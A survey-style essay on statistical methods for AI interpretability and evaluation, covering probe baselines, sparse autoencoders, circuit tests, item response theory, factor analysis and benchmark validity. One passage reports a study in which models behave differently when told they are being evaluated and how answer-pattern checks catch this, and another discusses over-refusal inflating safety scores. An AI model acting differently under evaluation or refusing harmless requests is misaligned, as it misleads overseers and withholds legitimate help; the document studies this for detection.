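For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, and the probe explained about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed the text. Random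 layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers kept it higher, and the final trained layers easily passed the significance test.

A probe can still find a good deal of information about sentiment or grammar in the layers that failed the test, but much of it was already available from the words. The test measures what training added, and with 1,000 sentences it could miss a small addition. In the sentiment task, the advantage over the random copies grew in later layers.

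The choice of null model also changes what is being tested. Randomising all the network's weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the trained later layers add anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the network.

### Control tasks for probes

Interpretability researchers had used random baselines before. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classifier's output, could still look plausible.

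For probes, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed randomising the labels instead of the network in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for parts of speech, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be a verb. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

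selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas earlier researchers had compared them to thermometers, which only take a reading. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy.

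*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether high accuracy on a control task always comes from the probe itself. Its probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another analysis in the paper suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that a word's random label depends only on which word it is, and activations usually contain that information. A low selectivity score may therefore reflect the information in the network's activations as well as the probe's ability to memorise.

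A control task is most informative when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 comparisons, so position alone could not explain their success. The average margins were 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

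### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to check, so researchers often automate the work. A language model reads text in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "legal terms". A language model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted words activate the feature. A high score on this task suggests the feature is interpretable.

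*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, features from random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one, but the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, which suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserved the identity of words.

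Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The trained networks had therefore developed something that the random ones lacked, but the score did not reflect it. A feature that responds only to the word "court" is easy to describe, so it scores highly whether or not the network has learned anything about law.

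Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These restricted versions nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
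| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version that matched trained autoencoders on interpretability was only partly random, because training could move each feature's direction until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough movement to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction.

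Their experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because the researchers knew the true features. They built activations from 3,200 features that varied widely in how often they were active. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

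### Testing a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, brought formal hypothesis tests to circuits. Their sufficiency test, for example, checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do:

1. Choose the quantity of interest, here how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's.
2. Build a reference group of 100 random circuits of a chosen size.
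3. State the null hypothesis, that the circuit beats random ones less than 90% of the time.
4. Count how many of the 100 the circuit beats.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if a count that high would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under it. The circuit has to beat at least 96.

Three stricter tests compare the circuit with an ideal. Equivalence requires that the circuit and the full model each do better on about half of the examples. Independence requires that the performance of what remains after removing the circuit be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires that removing any connection in the circuit matter more than removing a connection the researchers added at random.

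Shi and colleagues tried these on two circuits that engineers had built into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (completing a repeated sequence, as with "Dursley") | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
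| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the other discovered circuits come from toy models. Even so, both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary. But they include unnecessary parts, since removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and about half in the greater-than circuit had little effect on how well each matched the model.

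A pass on the stricter tests is weaker evidence than a fail. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis, which is less likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives such as apparent brain activity in a dead salmon, also makes it easier for a circuit to pass the minimality test.

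### Explanations as descriptive statistics

A finding can pass a significance test and still have an unclear meaning. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that this is the main weakness of many explanation methods. They view explanations as descriptive statistics of functions. SHAP, for example, condenses a model's behaviour around one case into a few numbers, much as a mean condenses a dataset into one. They argue that such a summary is useful only if it is clear which ordinary question it answers.

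People misread even simple statistics. They often take a p-value to be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but it is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Explanation methods are more complicated, and many have no agreed meaning. Bordt and colleagues argue that methods for scoring inputs cannot all be measuring the same idea of importance, since they often disagree. They also doubt that benchmarks can settle which method is best. Nobody would use a benchmark to choose between the mean and the median as a summary of incomes, because the choice depends on what someone wants to know about incomes.

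Bordt and colleagues extend the argument to probes and sparse autoencoders, which summarise a network's activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this view for claims about what a network does on ordinary inputs, but argues that it is not enough for claims about interventions, such as "this head carries out this step". Two networks could have identical activations in one head and identical outputs on every input, although only one uses that head. Any summary of those activations and outputs would be the same for both. To tell the networks apart, a researcher would have to change the head's activation and see whether the output changes.

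## Item response theory and factor analysis: estimating ability from answers

A benchmark score can be precise, with a small standard error, and still be a poor measure of ability. Psychometricians have two main tools for inferring abilities from answers. Item response theory (IRT) uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's properties together. Factor analysis, which is older, looks for a small number of abilities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

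### Why equal scores can hide different abilities

Two pupils who each get half the questions right may differ in ability, most obviously if one took a harder exam. They may also differ if they took the same exam, because some questions separate strong pupils from weak ones better than others do.

The two-parameter model, a common form of IRT, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

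Here θ is the test-taker's ability. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and the discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around b. Take two questions that both have a difficulty of 1:

| Discrimination | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A correct answer to the first question is good evidence of an ability above 1, while a correct answer to the second is weak evidence.

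Suppose a test has two questions of each kind. One pupil gets only the two sharp questions right, and another only the two blunt ones. Both score 2 out of 4, but their estimated abilities, the values that make their answers most probable, are about 1.9 and 0.1. The estimate depends on the total discrimination of the questions a pupil got right, which is 4 for the first pupil and 1 for the second. If all four questions discriminated equally, the two pupils would get the same estimate.

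Software estimates a, b and θ by finding the values that best fit the whole table of answers. The answers don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of ability to 1. Some versions of the formula also add a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing, such as 0.25 with four options, and a maximum below 1 for questions that even the best test-takers sometimes miss.

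### Shorter and adaptive tests

In 2016, John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu brought IRT to language processing by fitting it to people's answers. In 2019 they replaced the people with an "artificial crowd" of models. José Hernández-Orallo argued in 2017 that AI evaluation as a whole should estimate abilities instead of reporting scores on particular tasks. Most recent work aims instead to make benchmarks cheaper to run.

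IRT helps with this because it measures how much each question contributes to an ability estimate. Under the two-parameter formula, a question's information is a²P(1 − P). For a test-taker with an ability of 1, the sharp question in the table has an information of 1 and the blunt one 0.0625, so one sharp question is as informative as 16 blunt ones. At an ability of 4, a correct answer to the sharp question is almost certain, so its information falls to 0.01 and the blunt question is more informative, at 0.04.

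The best questions therefore depend on who is taking the test. An adaptive test makes use of this:

1. Start from a guess, such as average ability.
2. Ask the question with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate from the answer.
4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied adaptive testing to language models in 2025 under the name Fluid Benchmarking. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks and recovered the full model rankings at a cost at least 80% lower.

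A fixed short test is simpler. Kipnis and colleagues (2025) cut six capability benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined 28,632 questions. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* describes short forms of three popular benchmarks, based on the results of 591 models. A 60-question test is about as long as a human intelligence test, so people can take it too, and researchers could compare them directly with models.

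### Forty thousand questions and twelve models

IRT can also show what is wrong with existing benchmarks. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, analysed 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks, using a neural network to estimate four properties of each question: difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling. The network correctly predicted 80% of results on answers kept out of training, compared with about 72% for standard ways of fitting IRT.

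No benchmark did well on every property. MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked first of the 11 benchmarks for discrimination but tenth for information, while GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, ranked last for discrimination and first for information. This can happen because, under the formula for information, a sharp question contributes very little if nearly every model gets it right. Zhou and colleagues also found that many benchmarks were too easy for the best models of the time, and that models had probably seen many of the questions in training. When they used their method to choose a smaller set of questions, the resulting model rankings were closer to people's.

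However, the analysis used only 12 models. Twelve right-or-wrong results can form only 4,096 patterns, so most of the 41,871 questions must share a pattern with other questions, and the results can't distinguish questions with the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately chose eight strong models and four weak ones, so a question can seem to discriminate well only because it separates those two groups. The findings about whole benchmarks are more believable than the four numbers for any single question.

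### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Developers seldom test old and new models on the same benchmarks, because the old benchmarks become too easy. Exam boards have a similar problem with papers from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed it by applying the IRT curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

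C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is small when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) has 2.65. The research group Epoch AI keeps an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

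An outside measure supports the scale. Other researchers had estimated how long a task each model could complete, measured in human working time. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Because the method works with whole benchmarks, splitting one into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet done well on them.

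### What eight safety benchmarks measure

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks to 192 chat models. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. The others cover truthfulness, health requests, and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers counted a response as correct if the benchmark rewards it. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, so each model received up to eight ability estimates.

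They then used factor analysis to see how many distinct abilities lay behind the eight. The method treats each test score as a loading multiplied by a hidden factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the same factor and nothing else in common, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance the factor explains, here 81% and 64%.

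Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three after the benchmarks that loaded on them:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
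| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The over-refusal test in the table, OR-Bench-Hard, shows why an average safety score can mislead. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests and 0% on harmless ones, while a model that answers everything scores the reverse, so both average 50%. Real models show a milder version of this trade-off, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 between OR-Bench-Hard and two of the refusal tests in its group, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If a suite has more refusal tests than over-refusal tests, as this one does, the gains and losses only partly cancel, and a developer could raise a model's average by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

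For each factor, the researchers chose 25 questions and tried to recover the full scores of models they had kept out of the calibration. The 75 questions make up less than 2% of the suite. The table compares them with random sets of the same size:

| Factor | Error, chosen | Error, random | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
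| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Much of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, since 25 random questions already do fairly well. The errors of about 5% are probably proportions of the full score. A blog post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes them as proportions of a standard deviation, but errors that small would leave the rankings almost intact, with correlations above 0.99. Adaptive tests helped most when they were very short. With ten questions, they had 18–34% less error than random questions on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50, random questions did at least as well on five.

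IRT can also flag suspicious patterns of answers. A test-taker who fails easy questions but passes hard ones may be cheating or careless, even if the total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models told that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. It caught 90% of cases when the instruction applied to only one category of harm and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When the instruction applied to every question, the check caught only 35% of cases, because the model looked like an ordinary but stricter one. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those cases. The researchers caution that a model trained to deceive evaluators might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

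They also say that their data can't clearly decide between two factors and three, and that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks correlate. The third factor is the least secure because it rests on two benchmarks, the only two in the suite scored by searching responses for set phrases. A shared scoring method can produce a factor by itself. A short test that reproduces a benchmark's score is not evidence that the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in use.

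### A general factor in language models

Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904, after noticing that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called *g*. Patrick Kyllonen, in work for the OECD, says the general factor accounts for 30–70% of the differences between people. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* causes good performance or is just a useful summary of it. A general factor would appear without any general ability if each test drew on many small skills and any two tests shared some of them.

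Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were among the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on nearly all the tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56, but they concluded that ability was "not monolithic". Three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so the distinction may matter to developers. The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models, though they also ran a Bayesian analysis that works better with small samples.

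Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% they cite for people. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, and their common source and format could have raised the correlations. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four narrower abilities beneath the general one, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that statistical model failed because it implied negative variances. The model that fitted had one narrower factor, for knowledge and reading, and they arrived at it after seeing the data. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only acquired knowledge.

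The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with one another at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A single general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.43 on language modelling and 0.51 on reasoning reproduces all three correlations. The data therefore fit three related abilities and one general ability with narrower abilities under it equally well.

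### Is the general factor just size?

Human test-takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, but larger language models tend to do better on almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. (Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after.)

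Kearns analyzed how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 groups of reasoning problems. Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then replaced the straight line between ability and score with an IRT-style curve, because scores cannot rise above 100%, and added model size to the analysis as an influence on every ability. Kearns calls the result the structured capabilities model.

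| Model | Two largest factors | Misfit (RMSEA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| With the curve | 41% and 37% | 0.062 |
| With the curve and size | 41% and 36% | 0.068 |

RMSEA measures how badly a model reproduces the observed correlations, and researchers usually call values below about 0.06 excellent and below 0.10 acceptable. Adding size made RMSEA slightly worse but improved AIC and BIC, which measure how probable a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

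The table doesn't support the claim that accounting for size makes the dominant factor disappear. The factor had already split in two with the curve alone, and adding size hardly changed the shares. Size also explained 38% and 55% of the variation in the two new factors, so they are at least as closely tied to size as the old one was. When Kearns separately removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

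Kearns also tested predictions by holding out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimating abilities from the other 18, fitting them to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task, and predicting the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components, a relative of factor analysis, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Size alone did much worse, at 3.56. Kearns considers the earlier method's dominant component a proxy for size, but if it measured nothing else, the method should not have predicted so much better than size does.

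Release dates also account for some of the general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Removing the trend of newer models scoring higher on everything reduced this to 77%. Krakauer also reports that, on four benchmarks, the share of variance explained by one component fell from 92% among models released up to March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began training models specifically to reason. The later group has only four models, too few to establish a decline.

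### Models are not a sample from a population

The assumption about test-takers holds least well when these methods are applied to language models instead of people. Test publishers calibrate questions on thousands of people who resemble those who will later take the test. Language models are few, often closely related, and not a random sample from a larger group.

Question parameters are unstable when they are estimated from only a few models. If every stronger model passes a question and every weaker one fails it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested for this instability by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and found that those questions had only 28% as much discrimination in the other. Assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely raised the figure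 to 68%.

Many of the models are related, so even these small samples provide less evidence than their size suggests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variants of one another, and removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names. In the safety study, 36 of the 192 models came from one company, Alibaba. The design effect applies to related models just as it does to questions about the same passage. If 134 models came in families of six, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 38 independent models.

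Shared ancestry among models also affects the tests of shortened benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assigned models at random to calibration and testing, so a model in the test group could have a close relative in the calibration group. Excluding whole model families from calibration and testing on them would better show whether the 75 questions work for a new kind of model.

The third difficulty comes from how models are produced, and more data would not remove it. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Krakauer describes models as an engineered sequence, in which each is meant to improve on the last and developers aim at known benchmarks. Correlations across these models therefore partly reflect how companies select and develop them. For example, if every company added more mathematics and more code to its training data each year,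 scores in the two subjects would rise together even if no model used the same internal parts for both.

A factor found by comparing models need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. Psychologists face the same problem, since differences among people may not show how a single mind works, but AI researchers can do more about it. They could train one model further on mathematics alone and see whether its coding improves, or disable the parts it uses for mathematics and see whether its coding gets worse.

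## Construct validity: whether a benchmark measures what it names

Factor analysis can show that scores on several tests rise and fall together, but a researcher still has to name what the tests share, and the name may be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation given to a score. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety. AI researchers now apply it to claims that a benchmark measures reasoning, safety or mathematical ability.

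### Tests with nothing to check them against

An employer can check a test of manual skill by seeing whether high scorers do the job well, and a teacher can check a spelling test by asking whether its words are a fair sample of those the pupils were meant to learn. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests for which neither check is enough. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on an American Psychological Association committee that spent four years deciding what evidence a test needs before publication. Personality tests were a particular problem, because no single outcome settles whether someone is anxious, and even a psychiatrist's rating can be wrong.

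Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing an interpretation of a score the way scientists test a theory. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts how anxious people will behave in various situations, and so connects the trait to things researchers can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these connections a nomological network. An interpretation gains support when the scores fit many different predictions.

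In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

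Construct validation doesn't usually produce a single number for validity, but it can sometimes set limits. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and scores on a creativity test have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in scores is unrelated to creativity. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, roughly 0.60² = 36% or more of that variance reflects creativity. Creativity therefore accounts for between about 36% and 84% of the reliable variance.

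Cronbach and Meehl also described two problems that are now familiar from AI benchmarks. A low score on a mathematics test may not indicate weak mathematics if the pupils' mistakes show that they misread the questions. And if coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. They concluded that researchers validate an inference from a score, not the test itself, so the same test can support one claim but not another.

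### Four kinds of evidence

Cronbach and Meehl treated content and predictive validity as separate from construct validity, while many later writers treat them as parts of it. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added convergent and discriminant validity in 1959.

| Evidence | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the questions cover the ability in the name? | A mathematics benchmark should include awkward numbers as well as convenient ones |
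| Convergent | Do scores agree with other good measures of the same ability? | A model that does well on one set of school maths problems should do well on another |
| Discriminant | Do scores stay unaffected by other properties? | A score for recognising harmful requests should not rise just because a model refuses more of everything |
| Predictive | Do scores predict relevant results outside the test? | Models with better safety scores should give real users less dangerous help |

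Mathematics benchmarks often have poor content validity because they reuse exams. The AIME, an American competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles large numbers. Researchers have also found that some mathematics scores depend on how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

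Predictive validity is easy to confuse with performance on unseen questions, which machine-learning researchers already test. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) notes that benchmark scores often predict scores on similar test sets, but that claims about reliability in real use often lack support.

Agreement between benchmarks can also mislead. If two benchmarks draw their questions from the same exams, their scores will probably agree even if both leave out the same part of mathematics.

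### Does the attribute have to exist?

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

The requirement that an ability cause the scores used to measure it rules out some measures that correlate with it. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size goes up with reading ability because both increase with age. Someone could use shoe size to predict reading scores, but it doesn't measure reading ability, because learning to read doesn't make a child's feet grow. Language models' benchmark scores similarly tend to rise with model size and release date, so two benchmarks can be highly correlated across models without measuring the same ability.

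Cronbach and Meehl asked how much of the variation in scores a trait explains, which makes validity a matter of degree. Borsboom and colleagues define validity as something a test either has or lacks, so that only the evidence for it can be stronger or weaker. Their definition is awkward to apply to AI, because if a model solves mathematics problems with a hundred unrelated tricks, there may be no single attribute called mathematical reasoning for a benchmark to measure.

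Engineers could try to test the causal claim by improving a model's reasoning and seeing whether its score rises. But they would need other evidence that they had improved its reasoning and not, say, its familiarity with exam questions, and that evidence would have to come from the kind of network that Cronbach and Meehl described. So although Borsboom and colleagues explain more clearly what validity is, Cronbach and Meehl are more useful for establishing it.

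Many claims can avoid the dispute over whether a benchmark measures what it names. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises researchers to decide first whether a claim concerns a criterion, such as accuracy on a certain type of question, or a construct, such as reasoning. Claiming that a model answers 90% of such questions correctly mainly requires a fair sample of them, while claiming that it can reason requires much more evidence.

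### From fairness to language models

Computer scientists took up construct validity in research on fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019; conference version 2021) that many harms from automated decisions come from a mismatch between a concept and its measure. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted their future costs. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore likely to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

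The software could have passed a test of its cost predictions on new patients without revealing this problem. Jacobs and Wallach show that a check of predictive validity would have revealed it, because the same predicted cost corresponded to different states of health in the two groups. They list seven aspects of validity: the four in the table, plus whether scores look plausible (face validity), whether they support what researchers already believe about the concept (hypothesis validity), and what happens when people use them (consequential validity). *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applied the list to a measure of gender bias in search rankings.

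In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the criticism to benchmarks of general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, with rooms for arbitrary categories such as carrots. They compared the museum to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general vision or language understanding, but the tasks were largely ones that were easy to assemble, and no theory of vision or language determined which to include. Raji and colleagues accepted that such benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

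Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, set out a procedure for avoiding the problem. They adapted it from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, whose field has long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. The procedure has four levels, shown here for a test of whether a chatbot demeans social groups:

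1. Background concept: everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
2. Systematised concept: an explicit definition that names the groups and the patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease.
3. Measurement instrument: the annotators, their instructions and the rule for adding up their counts.
4. Measurement: the score that results from applying the instrument to a sample of the chatbot's replies.

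Researchers then check the result and revise the earlier levels if necessary. They have to change level 2 if the definition leaves out slurs, and level 3 if a software bug drops one of the patterns from the total. Separating the levels also lets people who know nothing about software debate the definition. Disabled people might point out, for instance, that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning.

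Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often seem to jump from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, gave only broad definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

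Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark builders follow such advice. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model to 522, and human reviewers to 445. The 29 reviewers then answered questions about each benchmark's target, tasks, scoring and claims.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
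| --- | --- |
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used a contested one, so only about 41% of the whole sample had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Readily available data was the only source of questions for 12.3% and a partial source for another 27.0%.

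The exact percentages are uncertain because most papers had only one main reviewer. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Whether a definition is contested is partly a matter of judgement, so I trust the figure for contested definitions less than the figure for statistical tests. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

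*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review to argue that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. The review doesn't show this, because a benchmark can measure its target well even if its authors never explained why. But Cronbach and Meehl had already warned that "Rationalization is not construct validation," and the 53.4% figure may be too high because it includes authors who only argued that their design was suitable.

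AI researchers borrowed the standard of construct validity from psychologists, who often fail to meet it too. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on measuring validity, so the validity of many popular tests is unknown.

### One benchmark, step by step

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems from 2021. Such a problem might read: "A baker makes 24 rolls, sells a third of them in the morning and five in the afternoon. How many are left?" The answer is 11.

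1. **Define the target.** GSM8K's authors say the problems use basic arithmetic and are useful for probing informal reasoning. They attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would label how much of each skill a problem requires, so that a low score can be traced to one or the other.
2. **Measure only the target.** A model can plan the solution correctly and still get 24 ÷ 3 wrong. The authors gave their own model a calculator, but other developers may not, which makes scores hard to compare. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, here 24 − 24/3 − 5, which software then evaluates.
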